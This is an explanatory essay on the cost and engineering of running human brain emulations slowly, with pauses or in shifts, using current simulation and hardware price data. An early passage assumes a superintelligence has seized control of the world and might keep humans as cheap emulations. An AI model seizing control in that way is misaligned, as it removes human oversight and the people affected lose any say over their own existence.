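# Running human emulations slowly, with pauses or in batches

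## What does it mean to slow, pause or batch an emulated mind?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that brain's owner would. The usual plan is to record how the brain's cells behave, map how they connect, and write a program that reproduces their workings. Nobody has done this for a human being. Technical writing on the idea dates back to at least 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published a roadmap that estimated, among other things, how large a computer it would take.

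An emulated person would be a running program, so they would not have to live at the same pace as the people outside. Whoever runs the program could run it slowly, pause it and resume it later, or give it an hour of machine time now and then.

That freedom matters to an argument about what happens to humans if AI takes over. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, has seized control of the world and has no use for people but cares about them slightly. It might keep them if doing so took almost no resources. Keeping eight billion people in their bodies requires a habitable planet. The AI could instead emulate them, which takes hardware and energy, and if it were in no hurry, it could run the emulations at a thousandth of human speed or leave most of them in storage most of the time. People who make this argument often conclude that the resources needed would be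 trivial. How much even a slightly caring AI would give up is disputed, but how much the emulations would need is mostly an engineering question, and the answer depends on how slowing, pausing and batching affect them.

### The state and the step

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulating a brain and emulating it. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the brain's chain of causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may produce convincing text in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely produce an invented answer. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

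The memory is somewhere in the emulation's state, which is all the data needed for the emulation to continue exactly where it stopped. For each neuron, the state includes the voltage across the cell's membrane and any other quantities the model tracks. For each synapse (a junction between two neurons), it includes which cells the synapse joins and how strongly. It also includes signals in transit. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-scale simulation in which the messages that carry nerve impulses have delays of about 76 steps on average and up to 354, so a copy of the neurons alone would lose every impulse still on its way. If the model uses random noise, the state also includes how far the random-number generator has got. If there is a simulated body or room, the state includes that too.

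Feng and colleagues also found a way to store very little of this. Their program regenerates its synapses from a random seed whenever it needs them, which in a test cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. This works because the team drew the wiring at random and the wiring never changes. A real person's synapses are a record of that person's life, so no short seed will regenerate them.

A program advances the state in small steps. The simplest model of a neuron in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats the cell as a leaky container of charge, and one step of it looks like this:

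$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}(E - V) + \frac{\Delta t}{C}\,I$$

Here *V* is the cell's voltage, *E* the resting voltage it leaks back to, *τ* the time this leaking takes, *C* the cell's capacity for charge and *I* the current arriving from other cells. If the new voltage passes a threshold, the neuron fires, and the program sends an impulse to the cells downstream and resets the voltage. The program then repeats this process for the next step.

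Δt is simulated time, typically 0.1 milliseconds according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so a simulated second takes 10,000 steps. The equation does not include clock time, which is the time that passes in the outside world. The new voltage is therefore the same whether a machine takes a tenth of a millisecond, a tenth of a second or a week to compute the step.

(Taking *longer* steps is a different matter. Lu, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, compared steps of 1 millisecond with steps a thousand times finer and found that the voltages differed by around 5% over one simulated second, with larger errors over longer runs. Coarse steps save work by changing the calculation. Slow running leaves the calculation alone.)

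### One day, three ways

Subjective time is time as the emulated person experiences it. The speed factor, *s*, is subjective time divided by clock time, so *s* = 1 is human speed and *s* = 0.001 is a thousand times slower.

Ruth is a hypothetical emulated person living through one ordinary day, from midnight to midnight, in simulated surroundings that run in step with her. Each second of her day takes 10,000 steps, so the whole day takes 864 million.

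Under slow running, at *s* = 0.001, the machine performs ten of those steps per second of clock time. Ruth's hour at breakfast takes almost six weeks. Her coffee cools a thousand times more slowly than real coffee, but she also thinks a thousand times more slowly, so to her it seems to cool at the usual rate. Her day, from one midnight to the next, takes 1,000 days, or about two years and nine months.

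Pausing an emulation means stopping the computation while keeping its state. Suppose Ruth runs at full speed until noon, when the operator halts the program, keeps the state for ten years and then resumes. Step 432,000,001 takes the result of step 432,000,000 as its input, just as it would have without the pause. For Ruth, noon still follows directly on 11:59, although her day takes ten years and a day in the outside world.

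Batch running repeats the pause on a schedule. The operator runs Ruth for one hour at full speed, pauses her for 999 hours, runs her for another hour, and so on. Her duty cycle, *g*, is the fraction of clock time she is active, here 0.001. Her day takes 24 spells with 23 pauses between them, so it ends about 958 days after it began. Over the long run, her subjective time accumulates at *g* times her active speed, so running her at human speed with a duty cycle of a thousandth gives her as much subjective time per century as running her continuously at a thousandth of human speed. An operator can also combine slowing with batching, for example by running her at half speed one day in five hundred.

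In each case the machine performs the same 864 million steps in the same order. If the simulation receives no unexpected input from outside, Ruth reaches midnight in the same state, with the same memories of the day. Philosophers disagree about whether such a computation would involve any experience.

Running an emulation slowly or intermittently lowers its running cost, which is the cost per year of clock time. It does not by itself lower the lifetime cost, which is the total cost of a given amount of subjective life, such as Ruth's day, because the operator spreads the same work over more years. The running cost also has a minimum, because somebody has to store Ruth's state for the whole 1,000 days, however slowly she runs.

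### How slowly brain simulations run now

Neuroscientists routinely run simulations in which simulated time differs from clock time, usually because they have no choice. In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer capable of more than 400 quadrillion operations per second. In *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025), the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo reports that the model has almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses (the conference paper's title gives 9 million neurons). Each model neuron is a branching tree of hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that a second of brain activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute. He called that quite impressive and said that very detailed simulations often run thousands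 of times slower than real time.

Lu and colleagues simulated a network on the scale of the human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, on 14,012 graphics processors. One simulated second took 65 seconds when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, 78.8 seconds at 15 times a second, and 118.8 seconds at 30. So on fixed hardware a simulated brain slows down as it gets busier, and an operator who wanted a steady speed would have to set it by the busiest moments and leave some hardware idle in the quiet ones. The same group's *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) traces the delay mainly to fetching data from memory and passing impulses between processors, with arithmetic contributing less.

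Their survey of earlier work shows how widely the ratio varies:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Clock seconds per simulated second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-scale cerebellum | 1 billion | not given | 0.78 | Lu and colleagues (2023) |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | up to 32 | GeekWire |
| Human-scale network | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 118.8 | Lu and colleagues (2022) |
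| Large network on the K computer | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | 322 | Lu and colleagues (2023) |
| Earlier network on the K computer | 1.86 billion | 11.1 trillion | 2,481 | Lu and colleagues (2023) |

The simulated cerebellum, whose anatomy is regular and repetitive, ran slightly faster than real time. At the other extreme, *Enabling Large-Scale Simulations With The GENESIS Neuronal Simulator* cites a model of a rat's hippocampus with only about 800,000 neurons but some 700 compartments in each. Simulating one second took four and a half hours on 4,096 processor cores, a slowdown of 16,200 times. In all these runs, a one-second pattern in the model still lasts one second of simulated time, however long the computer takes.

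None of these simulations emulates a person. The human-scale network of Lu and colleagues comes closest in one respect, because the team built it from brain scans of one of its members. But the scans divide the brain into cubes three millimetres on a side, each holding hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the program draws the individual connections at random to match the averages. Most of the network's neurons have at most 1,000 incoming synapses, while a human neuron may have 10,000, and the synapses are fixed, so the network does not learn. With some fitting, its activity could predict how pleasant the scanned man would find a set of pictures (a correlation of 0.575), but it has none of his memories. The newer simulation by Feng and colleagues has 100 trillion synapses, also fixed and drawn from scan-based probabilities; they report its processing rate but no slowdown. The Fugaku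 mouse simulation doesn't learn either, and it lacks the chemicals that modulate whole regions of the brain at once. Arkhipov told GeekWire that building such a model "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate."

In these runs, the two kinds of time differed by a factor of about 65 to 119 in the human-scale network and by thousands in some of the smaller models. The runs provide very little evidence about how much computing a faithful emulation would need.

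### Round numbers for eight billion people

Any estimate for all of humanity has to start from a figure per brain. The worked example assumes eight billion people, each needing 10^18 operations per second at human speed and 10^15 bytes (one petabyte) of state. These numbers are chosen to be easy to multiply, and published estimates range very widely around them.

The 2008 roadmap, as Zanichelli and colleagues restate it, estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 operations per second, and between 5×10^15 and 1.12×10^28 bits of storage (about 6×10^14 to 1.4×10^27 bytes). The ranges are wide because it is unclear how much biological detail matters. The low end is about right if simple neurons and synapses suffice, but far too low if an emulation has to follow chemistry inside the cell. The computing power in the worked example is a thousand times the lowest estimate,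 and the storage is close to the lowest estimate.

The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) currently gives about 10^19 operations per second and 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain. That is ten times the worked example's computing power and one to three times its storage. The storage figure has some practical support, because the whole-brain model of Feng and colleagues needed at least 4,608 nodes of their machine, which together have about 2.7 petabytes of memory. The computing figure is less certain. For a mouse brain, the web edition gives 5 to 10 quadrillion operations per second, while the full report gives about 0.1 quadrillion, a difference of fifty times or more. Programs that update a synapse only when an impulse reaches it could also reduce the computing requirement by a factor of about 100.

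The real requirement may well be higher. The two models behind the full report's estimates leave out the long-term changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation built to either could not form new memories. The Fugaku run suggests how much computation more detail might require. Feng and colleagues estimate that it sustained 7.31 quadrillion operations per second, so running that mouse cortex in real time would take about 32 times as many, or 2.3×10^17. The human cortex has some 21 billion neurons, over two thousand times the number in the model. Scaling by neuron count alone, which is crude, gives roughly 5×10^20 operations per second for the cortex only, five hundred times the figure in the worked example.

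The petabyte of state does not include the scans used to build the emulation. Images of a whole human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would take up more than a zettabyte (10^21 bytes) before compression, a million times the state in the worked example. The emulation's makers could in principle discard the images once they had finished and checked the model.

The machine in the worked example is enormous by 2025 standards. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, the supercomputer El Capitan performs 1.74×10^18 operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so in theory it could run one person at human speed with some capacity to spare. Eight billion people need 8×10^27 operations per second and 8×10^24 bytes, which is about 500 times the world's estimated digital storage for 2025.

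## How much does slowing down save, and where do the savings stop?

An emulation's running cost has two parts. The cost of computing falls in proportion to the speed factor, while the cost of storage is the same at any speed. If *M* is the yearly cost of storing her state and *K* the yearly cost of computing her at human speed, then

$$\text{running cost} = M + K s$$

This assumes the operator pays only for the computing Ruth uses, either because she runs on a smaller machine or because she shares a big one with many other people. For batch running, *s* is her active speed multiplied by the duty cycle.

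The cost of a given amount of life behaves differently. At speed *s*, one subjective year takes 1/*s* years of clock time, so it costs

$$\frac{M + K s}{s} = K + \frac{M}{s}$$

The computing term no longer contains *s*, while the storage term grows as *s* shrinks. A day of Ruth's life at a thousandth of human speed takes as much computing as a day at full speed, but it needs a thousand days of storage instead of one. Slow running is therefore a more expensive way to give somebody eighty years of life. It makes sense for an operator who wants to keep people going indefinitely on a small yearly budget, roughly the position of the slightly caring superintelligence.

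### The base speed

However slowly Ruth runs, her running cost can't fall below *M*, the storage floor. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out where this floor begins to matter. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of competing emulations, which he calls ems. After a few subjective centuries, an em's mind becomes too inflexible to compete with younger ones, so it retires, and a slow retirement is very cheap. Hanson wanted to know how slow the slowest retirees would be.

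Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, sets out his reasoning. If Anna runs twice as fast as Ben, she needs about twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. While computing is most of the bill, halving an em's speed nearly halves its cost. Once memory is most of the bill, halving the speed saves very little. The changeover comes at the speed where the two costs are equal, *Ks* = *M*, so the base speed is

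$$s^* = \frac{M}{K}$$

Halving the speed cuts the running cost by 49.5% at a hundred times the base speed, 25% at the base speed, and less than 5% at a tenth of the base speed. Running somebody at human speed costs *M* + *K*, and the cost can't fall below *M*, so slowing them down from human speed can reduce the running cost by at most a factor of 1 + 1/*s\**.

In *The Ghosts Of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson put the base speed between 10^-14 and 10^-6 of human speed, with a middle value of 10^-10. He based this on estimates of how much a brain stores and computes from Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts. Slowing an emulation from human speed to the middle value could cut its running cost ten-billion-fold. Grace notes that a mind running at that speed since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year, and gives a range of an hour to a thousand years, though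 the upper figure should be nearer fourteen thousand years for a mind at a millionth of human speed. At the bottom of Hanson's range, one emulated step of a tenth of a millisecond would take over three hundred years to compute.

Hanson is more cautious in the summary of *The Age of Em*, where he says that cost is probably proportional to speed down to at least a millionth of human speed, the top of the range in his post.

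### The worked example at 2026 prices

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, estimates that by the end of 2025 a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4×10^12 bit-operations per second. An operation on a 16-bit number counts as 16 bit-operations, so a dollar bought about 8.8×10^10 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The worked example needs 10^18 operations per second for each person at human speed, which would take chips costing about $11.4 million. If the chips last five years, *K* is about $2.3 million a year.

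For storage, Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports an August 2026 price of $1,216 for a 30-terabyte hard drive. The price comes from an index compiled by VDURA, which sells storage systems that combine flash and disk. A petabyte on such drives costs about $40,500. If they also last five years, *M* is about $8,100 a year, and the base speed is 8,100 divided by 2.3 million, or about 0.0035.

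| Speed factor | Subjective time per century | Running cost per year | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years | $2.3 million | $2.3 million |
| 10^-1 | 10 years | $237,000 | $2.4 million |
| 10^-2 | 1 year | $31,000 | $3.1 million |
| 10^-3 | about 37 days | $10,400 | $10.4 million |
| 10^-4 | 3.7 days | $8,300 | $83 million |
| 10^-6 | about 53 minutes | $8,100 | $8.1 billion |
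| 10^-10 | about 0.3 seconds | $8,100 | $81 trillion |

Slowing Ruth to a hundredth of human speed cuts her running cost by a factor of about 74. Slowing her tenfold again cuts it by a factor of three, and another tenfold cuts it by only a fifth. Slowing her from experiencing 53 minutes per century to a third of a second per century saves about two dollars a year. At these prices, slowing can cut her running cost by a factor of at most about 280.

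The last column shows what happens to the lifetime cost. Eighty subjective years cost about $180 million at human speed. At a thousandth of human speed they cost about $830 million, spread over 80,000 years, and more than three quarters of that is storage. (Nobody should expect 2026 prices to last 80,000 years, but if computing and storage get cheaper at the same rate, slowing still makes the same proportional difference to each year's bill.)

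The figure of 0.0035 depends on the price of disks, which is unusually high at the moment. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that hard drives and flash drives have both doubled in price because of demand from AI datacentres. VDURA's 30-terabyte drive cost $495 a year earlier, which would give a base speed of about 0.0014. Big buyers may be paying something similar now. Seagate, one of the main makers of hard drives, took in $4.23 billion in the quarter to 2 October 2026 and shipped 220 exabytes, according to *希捷电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report of its earnings call. That comes to about $19 a terabyte, which gives a base speed of 0.0017. If tape cost a tenth as much as the $1,216 drive for the same data, the base speed would be 0.00035.

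The figure for computing is probably too low, because it assumes the chips run at their peak rate, and brain simulations run far below that. The mouse cortex simulation reached less than 2% of Fugaku's peak, if it used the whole machine. An emulation that did no better would need over fifty times as many chips, which would lower the base speed to about 6×10^-5. Calculating with 32-bit numbers would halve that speed.

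Both sides of the comparison leave out some costs. The chips need servers, networks and electricity. For 8-terabyte disks, WirelessMoves' *Flat Prices for Storage*, a post on a personal blog, puts power and cooling at about €4 per terabyte per year, as much as the drive's own cost per terabyte per year. A 30-terabyte drive drawing the same ten watts would use about a quarter as much electricity per terabyte. An operator would also want at least one spare copy of Ruth, which would at least double *M*.

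The base speed in the worked example is therefore around 10^-3 or 10^-4, at least a hundred times faster than the top of Hanson's range.

All of this supposes that Ruth's state sits on disk, which is cheap but slow to read. Keeping it on faster media raises the floor a great deal:

| Where the petabyte sits | Price per terabyte | *M* per year | Base speed | Most that slowing can save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
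| Hard disk, Seagate's average | $19 | $3,800 | 0.0017 | 600 times |
| Hard disk, 30 TB drive | $41 | $8,100 | 0.0035 | 280 times |
| Flash, 30 TB enterprise drive | $753 | $151,000 | 0.066 | 16 times |
| Working memory, 32 GB retail kits | $7,800 | $1.6 million | 0.68 | 2.5 times |

The flash price comes from the same index as the disk price. The memory price comes from UA.News' *Amazon US memory and storage prices rise by 85–553%* (2026), which reports that Amazon was charging $250 for a 32-gigabyte kit in September 2026. Keeping Ruth's state in working memory would cost nearly as much as running her mind at human speed, and stopping her altogether would save only about 60% of the bill. So nearly all of the saving depends on keeping her on disk and loading her into a processor when her turn comes.

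### Why Hanson's figure was so much lower

Neither Hanson nor Grace shows the arithmetic behind the 2015 estimate, but figures from AI Impacts allow a fairly convincing reconstruction. Its *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a 2015 price of about $3×10^-9 for one operation per second of computing capacity. It puts a brain's memory at 10 to 100 terabytes, which would have cost $300 to $3,000 at $30 a terabyte.

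AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists the three levels of detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought most plausible. A network of simple spiking neurons needs 10^18 operations per second, a model of the electrical activity inside each cell needs 10^22, and one that also includes the cell's chemistry needs 10^25. At the 2015 price of computing, these would have cost $3 billion, $30 trillion and $30 quadrillion.

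Dividing $3,000 of storage by $3 billion of computing gives 10^-6, the top of Hanson's range. Dividing it by $30 trillion gives 10^-10, his middle value, and dividing $300 by $30 quadrillion gives 10^-14, the bottom. If that is how he got there, his middle value is for a model that follows the electrical activity inside each cell and takes ten thousand times as much computing as the worked example. The whole difference breaks down like this:

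| Input | Hanson's middle value, as reconstructed | Worked example, 2026 | Effect on the base speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 10^22 | 10^18 | × 10,000 |
| State | 100 TB | 1,000 TB | × 10 |
| Price of one operation per second | $3×10^-9 | $1.1×10^-11 | × 260 |
| Price of a terabyte | $30 | $41 | × 1.4 |

Together, these factors raise the base speed about 35 million times, from 10^-10 to 0.0035. The assumed computing per brain accounts for the largest share of the increase, and cheaper computing for most of the rest. The larger state matters less, and the rise in disk prices hardly matters.

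AI Impacts had other figures that would have given Hanson a much faster base speed even in 2015. Its lowest estimate of the brain's computing is 10^13.5 operations per second, which with $3,000 of storage gives a base speed of 0.03. It also tried measuring the brain by communication, counting how many connections signals cross each second. On that basis, its *Cost of human-level information storage* puts storage at between a twenty-millionth and a seventy-thousandth of the cost of computing. That measure has some merit, because moving data and passing impulses between processors slowed the human-scale simulations more than arithmetic did.

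Hanson's choice isn't unreasonable, though, because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. If it needs 10^22 operations per second and a petabyte of state, the base speed at 2026 prices is 3.5×10^-7. That is still several thousand times faster than his middle value, but it would leave far more room for slowing than the worked example does.

A more detailed model also has more state to store, though sometimes not much more. Suppose the model divides each of the cortex's 21 billion neurons into 500 compartments and stores ten four-byte numbers for each compartment. That adds about 0.4 petabytes, which is small compared with a 500-fold increase in computing like the one extrapolated from the Fugaku run. Detail of this sort lowers the base speed, but the base speed can be very low only if the emulation needs a lot of computing and little storage.

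### Has the ratio really held for four decades?

In the same Overcoming Bias post, Hanson justified applying 2015 prices to the distant future by saying that the ratio "apparently hasn't changed much over four decades". Grace similarly says that hardware and memory costs had been falling at roughly similar rates, but adds the condition that this continues.

We can test Hanson's claim by comparing the price of a gigabyte with the price of a gigaflop, meaning a billion operations per second. According to HumanProgress, a gigabyte in the early 1980s cost just under $1 million in 2018 dollars, about a fiftieth of the $46.4 million that a gigaflop cost in 1984. In 2015 a gigabyte cost $0.03 and a gigaflop $3, a ratio of one hundredth. Both prices had fallen more than ten-million-fold, while their ratio had roughly halved. Hanson was right on these endpoints, which is a rather impressive coincidence.

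By 2015, however, storage was no longer getting cheaper as fast as computing. AI Impacts' *Costs of information storage* (2015) says that storage had long been getting ten times cheaper every 4.6 years, but that prices hadn't fallen substantially since 2011. Computing was still getting ten times cheaper about every four years.

Computing has since become much cheaper relative to storage. Epoch AI's estimate implies a price of about $0.011 for a gigaflop at 16-bit precision, while a gigabyte on VDURA's drive costs $0.041. The gigabyte now costs three and a half times as much as the gigaflop, so the ratio of storage price to computing price has risen about 350-fold in eleven years. Some of that rise comes from a change in precision, because older prices usually refer to 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic. Counting in 32-bit operations halves the rise. The choice of hardware matters even more. AI Impacts'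 *AI Timelines* gives a range of $0.03 to $3 for a gigaflop in November 2017, depending on the processor and the precision, so the $3 of 2015 may have been a high price for its time.

Even so, computing is clearly getting cheaper relative to storage. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025. Niall, who has compared drive prices every June since 2012, reports in *Niall's virtual diary archives* (2026) that the latest increases had returned them to their 2020 level after inflation. If computing kept improving at that rate and storage prices stayed flat, the base speed in the worked example would reach 1 in about fourteen years. Storing Ruth would then cost as much as running her at human speed, and slowing her could never save more than half. I don't expect those two trends to last that long. The shortage of drives may well end,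 and a superintelligence would presumably design its own hardware. Today's price ratio is weak evidence of whether storage would be relatively cheaper or more expensive on that hardware.

### What a smaller state would save

The storage floor is proportional to the size of the state, and an emulation may need less than a petabyte. AI Impacts' *Information storage in the brain* estimates 10 to 100 terabytes because that is the common view among computational neuroscientists. Its own count of 1.8 to 3.2×10^14 synapses gives 180 to 320 terabytes at one byte per synapse.

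Measurements of real synapses point to a slightly smaller figure. The Salk Institute's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* reports that synapses come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is about 4.7 bits per synapse. With AI Impacts' count of synapses, that makes 106 to 188 terabytes. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports the same research as implying around a quadrillion bytes, the petabyte in the worked example. At 4.7 bits each, that would take about 1.7×10^15 synapses, at least five times as many as AI Impacts counts.

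These figures cover only the strengths of the synapses, and an emulation must also store which cells each one joins. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. A plain list of each synapse's target and strength therefore needs about 42 bits per synapse, or 0.9 to 1.7 petabytes, which brings the total back to the worked example's figure. Most of the list is the targets' addresses, which could be shortened. If nearly all of a neuron's targets were among the million cells closest to it, 20 bits would usually be enough for each address, and the total would fall to between 0.6 and 1 petabyte.

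If better compression shrank Ruth to 100 terabytes, storing her on the 30-terabyte drives would cost about $810 a year, and her base speed would fall to 0.00035. At 10 terabytes, the bottom of AI Impacts' range, those figures would be $81 and 0.000035. At human speed, going from a petabyte to 100 terabytes takes only 0.3% off an annual bill of $2.3 million. At a thousandth of human speed, the same compression cuts her running cost from $10,400 to $3,100 a year. Most of what remains is computing, so slowing her further is worthwhile again.

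## Is it better to run everyone slowly or to take turns at full speed?

At an average of one millionth of human speed, Ruth lives through about 32 seconds in each year of clock time. The operator can arrange those seconds in several ways. Under slow running, all eight billion people run continuously at a millionth of human speed. Under shifts, small groups take turns at human speed while everyone else stays in storage. Under common waking, all eight billion run at human speed for a day and then pause for about 2,700 years.

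Each schedule does the same amount of computing per century, but at 2026 prices the most expensive costs more than 800 times as much as the cheapest. Running people in shifts is cheapest because only those who are running need fast memory. But Ruth can talk only to people who are running when she is.

### Where a running mind keeps its state

Running eight billion people at a millionth of human speed takes as much computing as running 8,000 people at full speed. Taking turns therefore requires about 8,000 human-speed machines, each shared by a million people. While Ruth is running, her machine has to hold her petabyte of data in memory fast enough to run her at full speed.

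How fast the computer must read the emulation's state depends on how often the program reads each synapse. The neurons' own voltages change at every step, but they are a small part of the state (about 3.4 terabytes, at ten four-byte numbers per neuron). Nearly all the rest describes synapses, and an efficient program reads a synapse's data only when an impulse reaches it. If neurons fire seven times a second on average, as in one of the human-scale runs by Lu and colleagues, the program reads the equivalent of the whole state seven times per subjective second. At human speed, that is 7×10^15 bytes per second.

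Ordinary working memory is too slow for this. *Five-Minute Rule 40 Years Later* (Zhang, Mailthody and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an ordinary memory chip holds 3 gigabytes and supplies 3 gigabytes per second, so reading all of it takes a second. A graphics memory chip holds 2 gigabytes and supplies 80 gigabytes per second, which is fast enough, but by the paper's estimates it costs three times as much per gigabyte. Some brain simulators put the memory on the same chip as the processor, which provides far higher bandwidth than external memory, according to *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026).

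At the retail memory price used earlier, a petabyte of graphics memory would cost about $4.7 million a year. Processors would add $2.3 million, bringing a human-speed machine to $7 million a year. Shared among a million people, that is $7 each, on top of the $8,100 it costs to store each person on disk.

Under common waking, everyone needs a $7 million machine at the same moment, so nobody can share. The operator has to buy enough hardware to run all of humanity at full speed, then switch it off 99.9999% of the time. Switching it off saves electricity but almost nothing else. If the chips last five years whether or not anyone uses them, each set does 158 seconds of work before it needs replacing. The power supply also has to support eight billion people running at once, unless the operator stores energy during the pauses.

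Slow running needs very little processing hardware, about $11 worth of AI chip per person. It also lets one small processor handle a whole brain, so impulses never have to cross from one machine to another. But Ruth's state has to stay accessible all the time. At a millionth of human speed, a step of a tenth of a millisecond takes 100 seconds, and a neuron that fires seven times per subjective second fires about once every 40 hours. Keeping its synapses in working memory between firings would be wasteful.

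Computer scientists have a rule for this. Holding data in memory costs money for every second it sits there, while fetching it from a drive costs money per fetch, so the break-even interval is

$$T_{\text{break-even}} = \frac{\text{cost of one fetch}}{\text{cost of holding the data in memory for one second}}$$

Data that the program uses more than once per break-even interval should stay in memory. In 1987 Jim Gray and Gianfranco Putzolu put that interval at five minutes for the disks of the time. Zhang and colleagues get between about 5 and 34 seconds for small blocks of data on a new type of flash drive. Their result comes from a model, and several of the researchers work for a company that makes flash drives, but 40 hours is so much longer than 34 seconds that Ruth's state still belongs on flash. Flash would be the better choice even if the program read every synapse at every step, since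 100 seconds is also longer than the break-even interval.

Hard disks are too slow to supply each neuron's outgoing synapses whenever it fires, which takes about 600,000 separate reads per second of clock time. Zhang and colleagues put a hard disk at 100 to 200 reads a second, so Ruth's 34 disks could manage at most 6,800. Running from disk, she could reach only about a hundred-millionth of human speed, so a day of her life would take more than 200,000 years.

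So running someone at a millionth speed costs about $151,000 per year, the price of keeping a petabyte on flash. If the program does have to read all the stored data at every step, it needs the faster flash that Zhang and colleagues model. That flash holds a quarter as much per chip, so the cost rises to around $600,000.

### How long a turn should last

Shifts add a cost that slow running avoids, because the operator has to load each person into a machine and save them again afterwards. Let *D* be the size of the state, *B* the rate at which the machine can move it, and *T* the length of the spell in clock time. Moving the state takes *D*/*B* each way. As a fraction of the useful running time, the overhead is

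$$h = \frac{2D}{BT}$$

Loading an emulation of *D* = 10^15 bytes at *B* = 10^12 bytes per second takes 1,000 seconds, and saving it takes another 1,000. Together, that is 2.3% of a one-day spell but more than 33 times the length of a one-minute spell. To keep this overhead to at most a fraction *h* of the spell, the spell must last at least 2*D*/(*hB*), which is about 5.6 hours for 10% and 2.3 days for 1%.

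| Spell at human speed | Pause before the next | Overhead | Machines for eight billion people | Traffic, petabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 3,330% | 275,000 | 2,130 |
| 1 hour | 114 years | 56% | 12,400 | 36 |
| 1 day | 2,700 years | 2.3% | 8,190 | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 82,000 years | 0.08% | 8,010 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up loading and saving for the whole population. For one-day spells, the total is small. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Google has demonstrated 13 petabits per second inside its data centres, almost nine times that total.

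If each turn lasts less than about two milliseconds, moving people in and out would take more machines than giving everyone a permanent one. For the same reason, an operator can't imitate slow running by loading each person for a single step at a time.

The operator could avoid much of the delay by loading the next person while the current one runs. This requires a second petabyte of memory per machine. If the machine can also read and write at the same time, running each person for about 17 minutes at a time leaves no processor time idle. Some of the software for this exists on a small scale. *PhoenixOS* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that saves and restores programs on graphics processors while they keep running.

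The rate of 10^12 bytes per second also assumes that many disks work at once. A hard disk reads perhaps 250 megabytes per second, so if Ruth had 34 disks to herself, loading her would take 33 hours. Spreading her across some 4,000 disks, each of which also holds pieces of other people, would cut this to 1,000 seconds. The whole population needs about 270 billion disks, so enough would be available.

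### What saving and restoring costs today

Engineers routinely save running programs and resume them later, which they call checkpointing. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, restored 50 snapshots of small, isolated programs and found that the time was a fixed 0.32 seconds plus 0.0031 seconds per megabyte. For somebody of Ruth's size the fixed part is irrelevant, but at that rate loading her would take 36 days. (Their snapshots were millions of times smaller than Ruth, so the extrapolation mainly shows that one program reading from one source is hopeless.)

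Larger programs on graphics processors load faster. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, paused the training of a language model that occupied 54 gigabytes of graphics memory. Saving it to hard disk took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39. Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA Dynamo Snapshot*, introduced a similar system for trained language models. NVIDIA reports that restoring a 129-gibibyte checkpoint took 119 seconds with the standard software and 15 seconds with improvements it had not yet released. The hardware limit was 11 seconds. At the faster rate, about 9 gigabytes per second, a petabyte would take 30 hours to restore.

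But Ruth's machine would have thousands of processors. With 80 gigabytes of memory on each, it would take 12,500 of them to hold her. If every one had its own path to storage and loaded at NVIDIA's improved rate, she would load in about nine seconds. Whether loading speeds up like this depends on the storage. When Stoyanov and colleagues went from one graphics processor to four in the same family of servers, the saved data grew from 9.9 to 41 gigabytes and the restore time from 8.3 to 35 seconds, so the extra processors did not speed up loading. The 1,000 seconds in the worked example is therefore slower than ideal hardware might manage, but far faster than anyone has demonstrated for a petabyte. Neither system yet handles a program spread over several servers.

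Saving only what has changed since the last checkpoint would help. In *GPU Checkpoint/Restore Made Fast and Lightweight*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) cut the size of checkpoints by 86.6% this way, although the time fell by only 43.8%. Standard tools can't do this yet because every page looks modified when they copy graphics memory out, as Stoyanov (2026) explained in an October talk, *Enabling Incremental Checkpointing for GPU Workloads*. For Ruth, the time saved would depend on how many synapses change in a day, and only the time taken to write her back to disk would be shorter.

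An even better method is to leave the state where it is and connect a different processor to it. Li and Zhang (2026), in *CXLResume*, did this with a 6-gibibyte database in shared memory and cut the total time for saving and restoring from 15 seconds to 0.24, though on emulated hardware. The method doesn't suit people who spend nearly all their time paused, because their state would have to stay in expensive memory throughout.

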